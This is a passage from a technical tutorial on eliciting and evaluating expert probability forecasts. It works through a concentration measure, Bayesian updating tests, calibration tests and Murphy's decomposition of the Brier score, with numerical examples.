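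With intervals of equal width, multiplying the effective number of outcomes by the width removes most of this effect. If the ten intervals are each €5 wide, the expert's effective range is 7.37 × €5, or about €37. After merging, it is 3.78 × €10, or about €38. This works because C divided by the interval width approaches the integral of the squared density as the intervals get narrower. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) fits a normal or log-normal curve to each expert's quartiles, then uses that integral in place of Σpi² to calculate quadratic scores.

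### Calculating C for a panel

An analyst with several experts should calculate C for each expert before averaging. Suppose a colleague of our expert reports (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Each has a C of 0.38, but their average report is (0.35, 0.3, 0.35), which has a C of only 0.335. The average report looks less certain than either individual report because it also reflects the experts' disagreement.

Krüger gives the exact relationship for a whole family of scoring rules. The uncertainty of an averaged forecast equals the average uncertainty of the individual forecasts plus their disagreement. For C, this means

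C of the average report = average C − average squared distance from the average report.

The squared distance between each expert's report and the average is 0.045, which accounts for the drop from 0.38 to 0.335. An average forecast can therefore have a low C because the experts are unsure, or because they are confident but disagree. If they are confident but disagree, the client may want to respond differently, for example by arranging a discussion.

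### Cooke's information score

Studies of elicited beliefs do not seem to call Σpi² "informativeness", but many of them use the word for something else. The best-known example is the classical model of the Dutch-based mathematician Roger Cooke, a widely used method for weighting experts. As Cooke (2022) explains in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, the experts give quantiles, usually at 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%, and the analyst spreads the probability between them as evenly as possible. He then measures how far the result departs from a background distribution, which is often uniform over a chosen range. The formula is

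I = Σpi ln(pi / gi),

where gi is the background probability of the interval between two quantiles. Over a fixed set of equally wide categories with a uniform background, I equals ln n minus the Shannon entropy, so it ranks reports in the same order as entropy.

The range has to contain every expert's quantiles and the true value, if known, plus a margin. One expert's score therefore depends on her colleagues' estimates. Suppose her quantiles for a price are €40, €46, €50, €54 and €60. If the range runs from €0 to €100, her information score is 1.19. If a colleague's very high estimate stretches the range to €200, her score rises to 1.82. For this reason, Cooke warns against comparing information scores across studies.

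Unlike Cooke's score, C does not depend on an expert's colleagues, but it does depend on the categories the analyst chose. The two measures also suit different questions. When C is calculated on quantile intervals, every expert gets the same value, whereas Cooke's score measures how close together the quantiles are. Neither measure depends on what actually happened.

### How firmly the expert holds her probabilities

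If the expert is forecasting a coin toss and knows the coin is fair, she reports 0.5 for heads. She also reports 0.5 if she knows the coin is biased but not in which direction. C is 0.5 in both cases, but a few practice tosses would change her mind about the second coin and not the first.

The quadratic payment cannot distinguish the two cases, because her expected payment depends only on the overall probability of heads. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (Chan, Charness and colleagues, 2024) describes a laboratory experiment designed to separate confidence within one distribution, which C measures, from confidence about which of several distributions is right.

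In principle, an expert who is unsure which distribution applies should average over the possibilities. Suppose she thinks a price will fall in either the lower two or the upper two of four intervals, with both intervals in each pair equally likely. If she finds the two pairs equally plausible, she should report 0.25 for every interval, which gives a C of 0.25. If she reports only the pair she thought of first, her C is 0.5.

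People tend to make roughly this mistake. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, found that people's distributions were about as concentrated as the real distributions of outcomes, but not widened enough to allow for uncertainty about where the real distribution lay. People were aware of this uncertainty but did not know how to include it. A high C may therefore reflect only what an expert knows about ordinary variation.

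Answers of 50% are a particular problem because many people use "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, tried to find out how many such answers reflected a real belief. His data came from an American survey that asked people how much a $1,000 investment in a mutual fund would be worth in a year. Respondents first gave the lowest and highest values they thought possible, then the chance that the investment would exceed each of four amounts.

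The two sets of answers can contradict each other. Someone who puts the lowest possible value at $600 should be almost sure that the investment will exceed $500, so an answer of 50% suggests that she has no clear probability in mind. Using this kind of check, Gouret found that at least 65% of the 50% answers conveyed no information. Other answers were uninformative too, since answers of 50% made up at most 70% of the uninformative answers he identified. Gouret calls an answer informative if it expresses a sharp belief, which is different from having a high C.

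An analyst can ask directly how firm a reported probability is. In 2008, the US Health and Retirement Study asked respondents who answered 50% whether they thought the two outcomes were equally likely or were just unsure. The analyst could also ask for a range, such as "between 50% and 70%", but it is difficult to set a payment for a range. The expert does best to report 0.5 if the chance of A is really 50% and 0.7 if it is 70%, so with only a range in mind, she has no basis for choosing between these reports.

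Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, describe several earlier proofs that this indecision keeps any fixed scoring rule for ranges from working. Their solution involves the person who will use the forecast, who might act on the average of the range or on whichever end is worse for him. He tells the expert only the probability of each method, then draws one at random with those probabilities to determine her score. If she knew the method in advance, she could tailor her range to it. Singh and colleagues prove that, under this arrangement, an honest range is her best report.

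Even if the range were honest, C would not measure its width. For a yes-or-no question, ranges of 50% to 70% and 30% to 70% both give values of C from 0.50 to 0.58, so the analyst should record the width separately.

### Why C should never determine the payment

Paying the expert according to C rewards exaggeration. In the earlier example, where the payment was 25 + 25C dollars, the expert could collect the full $50 by picking a firm at random and reporting that it is certain to win.

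Less direct rewards create the same temptation. Experts have a reason to overstate their confidence if they learn that the analyst invites the most confident forecasters back or gives their answers more weight. Cooke's model gives weight to concentration, and Cooke acknowledges that an expert can raise her information score by placing her quantiles very close together. The model limits the benefit by multiplying that score by a measure of accuracy. Within a panel, information scores usually differ by a factor of less than three, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so an expert who narrows her intervals too far loses much more in accuracy than she gains in information. An analyst who uses C has no such safeguard unless he adds one, so it is simpler to calculate C after the reports are in and attach no reward to it.

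## Comparing reports before and after new information

A single value of C describes an expert's answer at one moment. To find out whether a briefing made the expert more confident, the analyst needs a second report after the briefing and some idea of how the expert's answer would have changed without it.

### The two-round procedure

The analyst asks the expert for a first report, provides the briefing, and asks again with the same categories, wording and payment rule. Changing the payment rule or the categories might change C even if the expert's beliefs did not change. In *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*, Palfrey and Wang (2009) asked students to forecast which of two colours other people had chosen in a game. The students' forecasts were on average 16 percentage points away from 50% under the quadratic rule but only 10 points under the logarithmic rule, although both rules are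 strictly proper. An analyst who switched rules between rounds could mistake this difference for a change in confidence.

A randomly chosen comparison group makes both reports without seeing the briefing. Its average sharpening reflects the effects of answering twice and of any public news between the reports, so the analyst subtracts it from the average sharpening in the briefed group. Ideally, the comparison group reads a text of similar length and style that contains nothing relevant, because how people receive information can also affect their answers. In the experiment in *Fooling Yourself* (2026), participants who received their information in a story departed further from Bayes' rule than those who did a plain urn task.

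If the analyst pays for both reports, a risk-averse expert can use one to hedge the other. For example, she might understate A's probability in the second round because her first report already earns her more if A wins. Palfrey and Wang prevented this hedging by paying for only one of the two forecasts, chosen at random. This halves the amount an expert loses on average by misreporting in either round, so the analyst has to double b to keep the incentive as strong.

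He should not pay the expert for improving her score between rounds, because she would then gain from a bad first report. Suppose he paid her $25 times the rise in her score. If she declared in her first report that the third firm was certain to win, she would lower her expected first score from 0.38 to −0.60 and raise her expected bonus by $24.50.

### What Bayes' rule predicts

Suppose the expert's first report is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and she is about to read a briefing less informative than the one in the earlier example. She thinks the briefing will favour A with probability 0.8 if A is going to win, 0.5 if B is, and 0.25 if the third firm is.

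Bayes' rule multiplies her probability for each outcome by the chance of getting the news she received given that outcome, then divides each product by their total. For a favourable briefing, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. They add up to 0.60, the overall probability of a favourable briefing.

| Briefing | Probability | Belief afterwards | C | Sharpening | Movement |
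|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to A | 0.6 | 0.667, 0.25, 0.083 | 0.514 | 0.134 | 0.044 |
| Unfavourable to A | 0.4 | 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.344 | −0.036 | 0.099 |
| Average | | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.446 | 0.066 | 0.066 |

A perfectly rational expert is less confident after the unfavourable briefing, but she has still learned from it that her favourite is weak and the contest is open. Her belief moves more than twice as far, in squared distance, as it does after the favourable briefing. An analyst who looked only at the fall in C might wrongly conclude that the briefing had confused her or that she had ignored it.

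### Why expected sharpening equals expected movement

The two averages in the last row are equal for any briefing, provided that the expert updates consistently. Write pi for her earlier probability of category i and p′i for her later one. Expanding the square of pi + (p′i − pi) and adding over the categories gives

Σp′i² − Σpi² = Σ(p′i − pi)² + 2Σpi(p′i − pi).

The left-hand side is the sharpening, and the first term on the right is the movement. The last term is positive when the news shifts probability towards the categories she already thought likely, and negative when it shifts probability away from them. It is 0.090 after the favourable briefing and −0.135 after the unfavourable one. These values average to zero when weighted by the probabilities of the two briefings, 0.6 and 0.4.

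They always cancel because the average of her possible later beliefs must equal her present belief. If she expected her probability for A to be higher on average next week, she should already hold that higher probability today. Expected sharpening therefore equals expected movement, and both are 0.0658 here. Movement is a sum of squares, so neither expected value can be negative.

The result also holds over any number of rounds if the analyst adds up the movement from each. C is 1 once the client announces the winner, so the expert's total movement from her first report to the announcement should average 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, whether the news arrives all at once or in small steps.

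### Which measures belong together

The choice of squared distance is not arbitrary. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, worked out which measures of information and uncertainty are compatible. They call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of the news to someone facing some decision. They proved that this is equivalent to three conditions:

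- News that leaves the belief unchanged contains no information.
- No news contains a negative amount of information.
- The order in which two pieces of news arrive does not affect the expected total.

A valid measure of uncertainty is zero when the outcome is certain and never rises on average when news arrives. Frankel and Kamenica proved that each valid measure of uncertainty pairs with a particular measure of information, so that the expected fall in uncertainty equals the expected amount of information. These pairs include 1 − C with squared distance, from the quadratic rule, and Shannon entropy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, from the logarithmic rule. In the briefing example, the fall in entropy and the divergence both average 0.102, while the squared distance averages 0.066. An analyst who compared the fall in entropy with the squared distance would therefore find a discrepancy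 even if the person reporting had reasoned perfectly.

Ordinary distance, without the squaring, has no matching measure of uncertainty. Suppose an expert gives event A a probability of 0.5 and then learns the outcome. Her probability moves by 0.5 whether or not A occurs. If she first receives a hint that moves her probability to 0.75 or 0.25, the expected total distance rises to 0.625, although she ends up knowing the same thing about A. The expected total of the squared changes is 0.25 with or without the hint.

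Frankel and Kamenica also connect squared distance to practical decisions. Suppose a supplier will prepare for A's design only if its probability exceeds 0.5. He benefits from news that moves his belief from 0.49 to 0.9, but not from news that moves it from 0.51 to 0.9. For a yes-or-no question, squared distance is proportional to the average value of the news to someone who is equally likely to face any such threshold. The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1.

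The same theory determines when a buyer can pay for information according to how far it moves his beliefs. Suppose a seller receives documents over two periods and can hold some back. If the buyer pays for each disclosure according to the squared distance it moves his belief, the seller gains nothing on average by delaying. Any payment rule outside the valid class gives the seller a reason to delay in some situations. Paying this way works because the buyer can judge the documents himself, whereas an expert who only states probabilities could make up changes in them.

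### Testing many updates

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned the equality into a test of whether people update rationally. The analyst subtracts the sharpening from the movement for each update and checks whether the average difference, called excess movement, is too far from zero to be due to chance. The analyst does not need to know what news each person received or how they should have interpreted it.

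Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the equality with two tosses of a fair coin. Someone who is asked for the probability of two heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0% and stays there. If it is heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%. Her total squared movement is 1/16 in the first case and 5/16 in the second, which averages 3/16. This equals her initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75. Because Augenblick and Rabin count the change in the probability of only one of the two outcomes, their figures for yes-or-no questions are half the size of ours.

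They applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who made 593,218 forecasts of 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The organizers paid the volunteers for taking part, but not for accuracy. The volunteers' beliefs moved 20% more than the reduction in their uncertainty justified, and 64% of them had positive excess movement. Excess movement also seemed to be a stable trait. Among volunteers who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

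Augenblick and Rabin also tested two sources that are not individual people:

- The baseball website Fangraphs estimates each team's chance of winning after every play. Over 11,753 games, its probabilities moved about 7% too little.
- On the betting exchange Betfair, the probabilities implied by prices in 286,257 sporting events moved about 5% too much. The excess fell to about 1% after Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades.

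The Fangraphs result shows that an algorithm can fail the test too. This one looks up how often teams in similar situations won in the past. If it uses a detail of the game at one point and ignores that detail later, its probabilities can shift in a predictable direction.

### Why one update proves little

An expert's C can fall after a briefing, or her belief can jump, even if she makes no mistake, because the equality holds only on average. Augenblick and Rabin calculated how much movement would be suspicious in a single series of forecasts that starts at 50% and ends with the outcome. On their scale, total movement should average 0.25. It can exceed 5 in at most 5% of cases, because otherwise the average would be above 0.25. They lowered the limit of 5 to about 2.07 and believe the true limit is close to 1.31. A single update can't reach any of these limits, because its squared movement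 is at most 1.

Too little movement is even harder to detect in one series. Suppose a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, and an observer initially gives him an even chance of avoiding one. Each day without a gaffe slightly raises the observer's probability of a win, until it reaches 100%. If the campaign has many days, the total squared movement is tiny even though the observer has made no error.

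For their main test, Augenblick and Rabin recommend enough updates to produce a total movement of at least 3 on their scale, or about 6 on ours for a yes-or-no question. If each briefing produced a movement of 0.066, as in our example, the analyst would need about 90 updates, from one expert or several.

### What excess movement and excess sharpening suggest

If movement exceeds sharpening on average, people are changing their minds without a matching gain in certainty. Excess sharpening means they are becoming confident with too little movement. Augenblick and Rabin modelled four common biases and compared each with a Bayesian who sees the same news. The table shows the typical pattern over a series of updates when the biases are strong enough.

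| Bias | Movement | Sharpening | What the test finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving news too much weight | Too high | Too high | Excess movement |
| Giving news too little weight | Too low | Too low | Excess sharpening |
| Giving earlier beliefs too little weight | Too high | Too low | Excess movement |
| Giving earlier beliefs too much weight | Too low | Too high | Excess sharpening |

The test alone therefore cannot distinguish overreaction to news from neglect of earlier knowledge, although the two have opposite effects on confidence. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) shows that someone who underweights her earlier beliefs can overreact to each piece of news and still be too moderate on average. She may even become less confident after supportive evidence. Suppose she gives A a probability of 0.8, then receives news that is 1.5 times as likely if A will win as if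 it won't. Bayes' rule gives 0.86, but if she uses only the news, she drops to 0.6.

The test is also weak when people start near an equal split. If our expert treats the briefing as if two independent briefings had agreed, then with the true frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4, her average movement is 0.188 and her average sharpening is 0.184. Both are nearly three times as large as they should be, but they differ by only 0.004. From an exactly equal split, movement and sharpening are always identical, so the test cannot detect any error. To catch this kind of overreaction, the analyst has to know how informative the briefing was and work out the correct answer.

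### Weak news and strong news

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed 500 people a card from one of two decks and asked for the probability that it came from each. One deck had more spades and the other more diamonds, and the researchers varied the proportions. People changed their answers too much when the decks were nearly alike, which made the card weak evidence, and too little when the decks were very different.

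Their explanation is that people can usually tell which way the news points, but not how strong it is. Unsure of its strength, they treat it as closer to average than it is. In an earlier version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues fitted the formula

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76,

where strength is the logarithm of the odds that a card gives when both decks are equally likely. By this formula, people treat a card that should lead to 52% as if it justified 53%, and one that should lead to 90% as if it justified only 83%. The switch from overreaction to underreaction comes at about 64%.

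The effect on C can be large. Starting from an equal split, the 90% card should raise C by 0.32, but the formula predicts a rise of only 0.22. The 52% card should raise C by 0.0008, but the formula predicts 0.0021. An analyst who used sharpening to compare two briefings would therefore underestimate how much more informative the better one was.

The pattern also appears outside experiments with cards. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans for a team's chance of winning at different points in a game. A basket usually matters less in the first quarter than in the fourth. The fans overreacted to early baskets and underreacted to late ones. Sports betting and stock index options gave similar results. In the options data, the probabilities moved too much when the outcome was months away. In the last two weeks before a contract expired, they moved too little or about the right amount.

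These findings help explain why laboratory studies have mostly found underreaction, while market prices often seem to overreact. The laboratory studies mainly used strong signals, whereas most daily news about a distant outcome is weak. The theory assumes that people notice the news and know which way it points, so it doesn't cover an expert who skips a dull briefing.

### When the expert doubts the source

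An expert may also respond weakly because she doesn't fully trust the briefing. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, model someone who follows Bayes' rule but is unsure whether the source has described its evidence accurately. In place of the stated probability of the news under each outcome, she uses

τ × stated probability + (1 − τ) × alternative probability,

where τ is her trust in the source and the alternative is what she suspects might really be going on.

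Suppose our expert gives equal weight to the stated account and to the possibility that the writer favours A. A writer who favours A would give a favourable briefing 90% of the time, whoever was going to win. A favourable briefing then moves her probabilities only to (0.567, 0.28, 0.153). Her C rises to 0.42 instead of 0.51, even though she has updated correctly given her beliefs about the writer.

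Her trust, τ, also falls from 0.5 to 0.4, because a favourable briefing is what she would expect from a biased writer. An unfavourable one would raise it to 0.8. In this model, the rarity of the news also matters. If the source had said that a favourable briefing was ten times less likely under every outcome, Bayes' rule with full trust would give the same answer as before. But the doubtful expert would find bias a much better explanation, and A's probability would rise only to 0.51. Noor and Yang compare this to an email from a colleague asking for money, which is so unusual that the recipient suspects a scam.

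Misplaced distrust can also produce excess movement. If the writer is unbiased, the doubtful expert's average movement is 0.029 and her average sharpening is only 0.008. The analyst would find a large excess even though her only mistake is about the source. He can check for this by asking her, before she reads the briefing, how likely she thinks each kind of news is under each outcome. He can then calculate from her answers the update consistent with her view of the source.

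### Random errors in the reports

Experts also make random errors. An expert who believes a probability is 0.50 may report 0.45 today and 0.55 tomorrow. If the errors average zero and are unrelated to the belief, they raise the expected C of a report by the sum of their variances. With three categories and a standard deviation of 0.05 for each error, the sum is 3 × 0.05² = 0.0075, so a belief with a C of 0.38 produces reports with an average C of about 0.388.

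If the errors are equally large in both rounds, their effect on C cancels out and the average sharpening is correct. The average movement is still too high, because independent errors in the two reports add to the distance between them. In this example they add 0.015, so for an expert who updates perfectly, the analyst would find an average movement of 0.081 instead of 0.066, which is 23% too much.

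Augenblick and Rabin calculated that, to explain the excess movement among the geopolitical forecasters, such errors would need a standard deviation of 13 percentage points when the true belief was 50%. They found errors that large implausible. Rounding had small and erratic effects in their simulations. Rounding to the nearest 5% barely changed the result in one case, while rounding to the nearest 10% created about 9% too much movement.

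Beliefs should not change without news, so the analyst can correct for errors by subtracting the comparison group's excess movement from the briefed group's. The correction will be too small if people without news repeat their first answer, errors included, while those with news work out a new one.

Errors can also bias the measured sharpening if their size changes between rounds. An expert who answers the first question carelessly and the second carefully will have an inflated first C, which hides some of the sharpening. The same thing can happen when news brings her close to certainty, because probabilities near 0 or 1 leave less room for error in her second report.

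### Sharpening in a group

A group's average forecast can become more concentrated even though none of its members has. Since the C of the average report is the members' average C minus their disagreement, as in the earlier panel example, the change between two rounds is

sharpening of the average report = average sharpening of the members + fall in disagreement.

Suppose one expert reports (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and a colleague reports (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Each report has a C of 0.66, but their average, (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), has a C of 0.415. If the colleague is persuaded and adopts the expert's report, the C of the average rises to 0.66, even though neither person is more confident than before.

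If they compromise instead and both report (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), the average and its C of 0.415 stay the same, but each member's C falls by 0.245. An analyst who tracked only the average would see large sharpening in the first case and no change in the second, so he should calculate sharpening for each person and report the change in disagreement separately.

Palfrey and Wang's experiment shows how people converge when they see one another's forecasts. They divided 48 Princeton students into groups of four. Each student watched the record of a game that other people had played in an earlier experiment and forecast a player's next choice. The students then saw the other three group members' forecasts and could revise their own before learning what the player had chosen. They did this 35 times and were paid by the quadratic, logarithmic or linear rule.

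| Rule | Students revised | Group's forecasts moved closer together | Moved further apart | Student's forecast became more accurate | Became less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 37% | 51% | 24% | 19% | 18% |
| Logarithmic | 57% | 49% | 48% | 31% | 26% |
| Linear | 32% | 44% | 28% | 18% | 15% |

Disagreement within the groups fell significantly on average under all three rules. Students whose first forecast was far from the others' tended to change it most. Under the quadratic rule, the fall in disagreement made the C of a group's average forecast rise by about 0.01 more than the average C of its members. The forecasts became slightly more accurate on average, but the differences were not statistically significant.

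The students had little to learn from one another because everyone in a group had watched the same record. Experts with different private knowledge might gain more by comparing forecasts. But the experiment gives reason not to treat agreement as evidence of knowledge. In a two-round study, the analyst should keep the experts' reports private until the second round is over, unless the study is about the effect of sharing them.

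### Beliefs about COVID-19 deaths

Outside the laboratory, news arrives continuously and the analyst can't withhold it from a comparison group. Harrison, Hofmeyr and colleagues (2022) studied beliefs under these conditions in *Subjective beliefs and economic preferences during the COVID-19 pandemic*. In six waves from May to October 2020, they asked 598 students at Georgia State University how many people in the United States would have died of COVID-19 by 1 December. The students spread 100 tokens over ten intervals and were paid by the quadratic rule. The official count was 269,763.

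Harrison and colleagues used the answers to estimate a distribution of beliefs for each wave, allowing for risk attitudes and differences in the students' backgrounds.

| Wave | Estimated average compared with the outcome | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May | 40,007 too low | 75,089 |
| 30 June | 12,115 too low | 76,610 |
| 31 July | Too high | 78,246 |
| 31 August | 5,823 too high | 34,242 |
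| 29 September | 71,157 too high | 60,985 |
| 29 October | 4,819 too low | 10,180 |

Confidence, as measured by the standard deviation, barely changed over the first three waves, rose sharply in August, fell in September and rose again in October. Harrison and colleagues suggest that a summer surge in infections in the South, where most of the students lived, made the likely course of the epidemic more salient.

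Some of the increase would have happened anyway, because the target date stayed the same and each month replaced part of the forecast with deaths that had already occurred. The process is not always smooth. In September, the estimated distribution became wider and its average moved much further from the eventual count.

These figures do not measure sharpening in the sense used here, because each wave questioned different students. A narrower distribution could mean that individuals became more certain, that they disagreed less, or that the samples differed. An analyst also could not compare C directly across waves, because the researchers used several sets of intervals and based them on epidemiological forecasts that changed during the year. To separate these explanations, the analyst would have to question the same people in every wave, using the same intervals.

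## Checking whether the confidence was justified

Since C measures concentration and not accuracy, a rise in C after a briefing shows only that an expert has become more confident. To find out whether her confidence was justified, the analyst has to compare her reports with the outcomes of many questions.

### The gap between expected and realised score

An honest expert expects a quadratic score of C. If category k occurs, she receives 2pk − C, where pk is the probability she reported for it. Her shortfall is the difference:

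C − (2pk − C) = 2(C − pk).

If she reports (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and her favourite wins, she scores 0.94, which is 0.28 more than she expected. If another firm wins, she scores −0.46, which is 1.12 less than she expected. When her probabilities are right, these differences average to zero, because 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.2 × 1.12.

The average shortfall is also zero for any calibrated report, because if each category occurs as often as she says, the average of pk is Σpi², which is C. If the categories occur with frequencies ti instead, the average shortfall is 2Σpi(pi − ti). It is positive when she is overconfident, meaning that the categories she thought likely occur less often than she said, and negative when she is underconfident.

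Luck also produces shortfalls, so the analyst needs to know how large an average could arise by chance. Under the stated probabilities, the variance of the shortfall on one question is

4(Σpi³ − C²).

An expert's shortfall on a question is the expected score, calculated from the reported probabilities, minus the actual score. If those probabilities are right, the variance of the shortfall is 0.062 for a report of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and 0.314 for (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). To test a set of independent questions, the analyst divides the sum of the shortfalls by the square root of the sum of their variances. With many questions, a calibrated expert's result is above 2 or below −2 only about 5% of the time.

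The statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed this test in 1986 for medical forecasts. *Predicating Predictivity* (2019) states it for any number of outcomes and suggests using it in reverse to catch cheating at chess. If a model forecasts human moves well, an extreme result suggests that the player had help. The test also doesn't require sorting the forecasts into groups, as calzone's software guide *Spiegelhalter’s Z-test* notes, so it avoids an arbitrary choice.

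### Twenty contracts

Suppose the expert forecasts 20 unrelated contracts, each with three bidders. Before reading the briefings, she gives the bidders probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 every time. The firms she ranked first, second and third win 10, 6 and 4 contracts. After the briefings, she gives 0.8 to one firm for each contract, not always her earlier favourite, and 0.1 to each of the other two. Her new favourites win 12 contracts.

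| | Before the briefings | After the briefings |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Average score | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Average shortfall | 0 | 0.28 |
| Test result | 0 | 2.24 |

Her C rose by 0.28 after the briefings, but her average score did not change. With a payment of 25 + 25S dollars, she now expected $41.50 per contract but still received $34.50, as she had before the briefings. If her favourites each had an 80% chance, they would win 12 or fewer of the 20 contracts only about 3% of the time.

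The briefings did help her, since her favourites won 12 times instead of 10. If she had reported (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), her average score would have risen to 0.44, but her overconfidence cancelled all of that gain.

The test needs a lot of data to detect smaller errors. If her favourites won 75% of the time instead of 80%, the average shortfall would be 0.07, and the expected result would reach 2 only after about 256 contracts.

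### What the test misses

Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out. Suppose an expert answers a set of yes-or-no questions. On half of them she is 80% sure but right 70% of the time, and on the other half she is 70% sure but right 85% of the time. Her average shortfall, meaning the quadratic score she expected minus the one she received, is exactly zero, even though she is right more often when she is less sure.

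Bröcker (2022), in *Uniform calibration tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, explains that calibration is difficult to test because it concerns the whole relationship between forecasts and frequencies. Bröcker's tests therefore add up the deviations across the range of forecasts and use the largest running total. With fewer data, the analyst can at least run the shortfall test separately for the expert's more confident and less confident reports.

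Related questions can also distort the result. If one change in government policy decides many of the contracts, the expert may be wrong about all of them for the same reason. Suppose the correlation between the shortfalls on any two contracts is 0.2. The variance of the total is then 4.8 times as large as the test assumes, so the result should be 1.02, not 2.24. The analyst should also test the two rounds separately, because both reports on a contract are scored against the same outcome.

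A uniform report, which gives every category a probability of 1/n, always passes because pk equals C whatever happens, so both the shortfall and its variance are zero. The test therefore provides no evidence about an expert who says "one third each" for every contract, even if A wins them all.

The test also checks only the probabilities an expert reports, which may differ from what she believes. In the earlier example, a risk-averse expert who believed (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) reported about (0.714, 0.143, 0.143). If her belief is right, her average shortfall is about −0.10, so she looks underconfident even though her belief is perfectly calibrated.

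### Murphy's three parts

In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to split the average Brier score into three parts. The analyst groups together all the occasions on which the forecaster gave the same report and finds how often each outcome occurred in each group. Then

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty.

- Calibration error is the average squared distance between the reports and the frequencies in their groups.
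- Resolution is the average squared distance between the frequencies in the groups and the overall frequencies. It is high if the forecaster's reports separate occasions with different outcomes.
- Base uncertainty is the Brier score of someone who always reports the overall frequencies.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to other proper scoring rules and to more than two categories.

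An example in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) shows why the split is useful. Two forecasters, here called Ann and Ben, each give a probability of rain for 1,000 days. Both use each of the probabilities 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95% for 100 days. Ann's probabilities match the frequencies exactly. It rains on 1 day in 100 when Ben gives a probability below 50%, and on 99 days in 100 when he gives one above 50%.

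| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Average C | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.155 |
| Resolution | 0.165 | 0.480 |
| Base uncertainty | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.335 | 0.175 |

Ben's score is nearly twice as good, although his probabilities are badly wrong. The logarithmic rule also prefers him.

When the groups are small, the frequencies vary by chance, and the analyst can mistake this variation for calibration error or resolution. A perfectly calibrated expert who reports (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) ten times will, on average, show a calibration error of 0.034. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the split therefore overestimates how well a forecaster could score after correcting her probabilities.

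### Rewarding honesty and rewarding quality

Nane and Cooke use the example of Ann and Ben to argue that rewarding honesty is different from rewarding quality. A proper scoring rule gives each forecaster a reason to state what he believes, but a forecaster whose probabilities don't match the facts can still get the better total. They also imagine an expert who gives heads a probability of one half on each of 100 coin tosses. The expert gets the same total score for 100 heads as for 50 heads and 50 tails, although 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence that the coin was unfair.

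The example of Ann and Ben is less damaging than it looks, because Ben knows more about the weather. Suppose a builder covers a site whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50%. He covers it on 500 days with either forecaster, but leaves it uncovered on 125 rainy days with Ann and only 5 with Ben. At every other threshold, he also covers the site equally often with either forecaster and leaves it uncovered on fewer rainy days with Ben. Ben's fault is underconfidence, which the shortfall test easily detects, with a result of about −14.

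Ben's errors matter more to someone who uses his probabilities to set prices. If an insurer charged $55 for $100 of cover against rain whenever Ben said 55%, it would pay out on 99 out of 100 such days. The insurer could correct Ben's probabilities using his record, but not from his latest forecast alone.

The coin example shows a real gap in the quadratic score. The shortfall test has the same gap, because a uniform report always passes that test. Murphy's split fills the gap by giving a calibration error of zero for 50 heads and 50 tails, but 0.5 for 100 heads. An analyst can therefore keep the quadratic score for payment and check calibration separately. Nane and Cooke are right that a total score is a poor way to decide whose probabilities to trust.

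### The sharpest forecasts that remain calibrated

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose choosing the most concentrated forecasts among those that are calibrated. An analyst using C would therefore first check whether each expert's probabilities match the outcomes, and only then treat a higher C as an advantage.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster's average C exceeds the C of the overall frequencies by exactly the forecaster's resolution. Ann's average C is 0.665 and the overall frequencies have a C of 0.5, so her resolution is 0.165. Ben has the same average C, but we can learn little about his resolution from it because he is not calibrated.

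Gneiting and colleagues show why calibration alone is not enough. They simulated 10,000 occasions on which the outcome varied around an average that changed each time. One forecaster knew the current average and gave the correct distribution, with a standard deviation of 1. Another knew only the long-run pattern and always gave the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The researchers recorded the percentile of each forecast at which the outcome fell. These percentiles were evenly spread for both forecasters, as they should be when forecasts are calibrated, so only sharpness distinguished the forecaster who knew more.

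A third forecaster passed each task at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts were always too high, another's were always too low, and the third's were too wide. Every forecast was wrong, but the errors almost cancelled out, so the percentiles looked evenly spread. The principle therefore depends on how strict the calibration check is. Gneiting and colleagues conjecture that under a strict enough check, the sharpest calibrated forecasts would be the ideal ones, but their simpler definitions of calibration are not strict enough.

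### Statistical accuracy in Cooke's model

Cooke's Classical Model also prioritizes calibration, but it measures it differently and uses the result to weight each expert. The experts answer test questions from their field whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For a well-calibrated expert who gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest quantile, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the highest.

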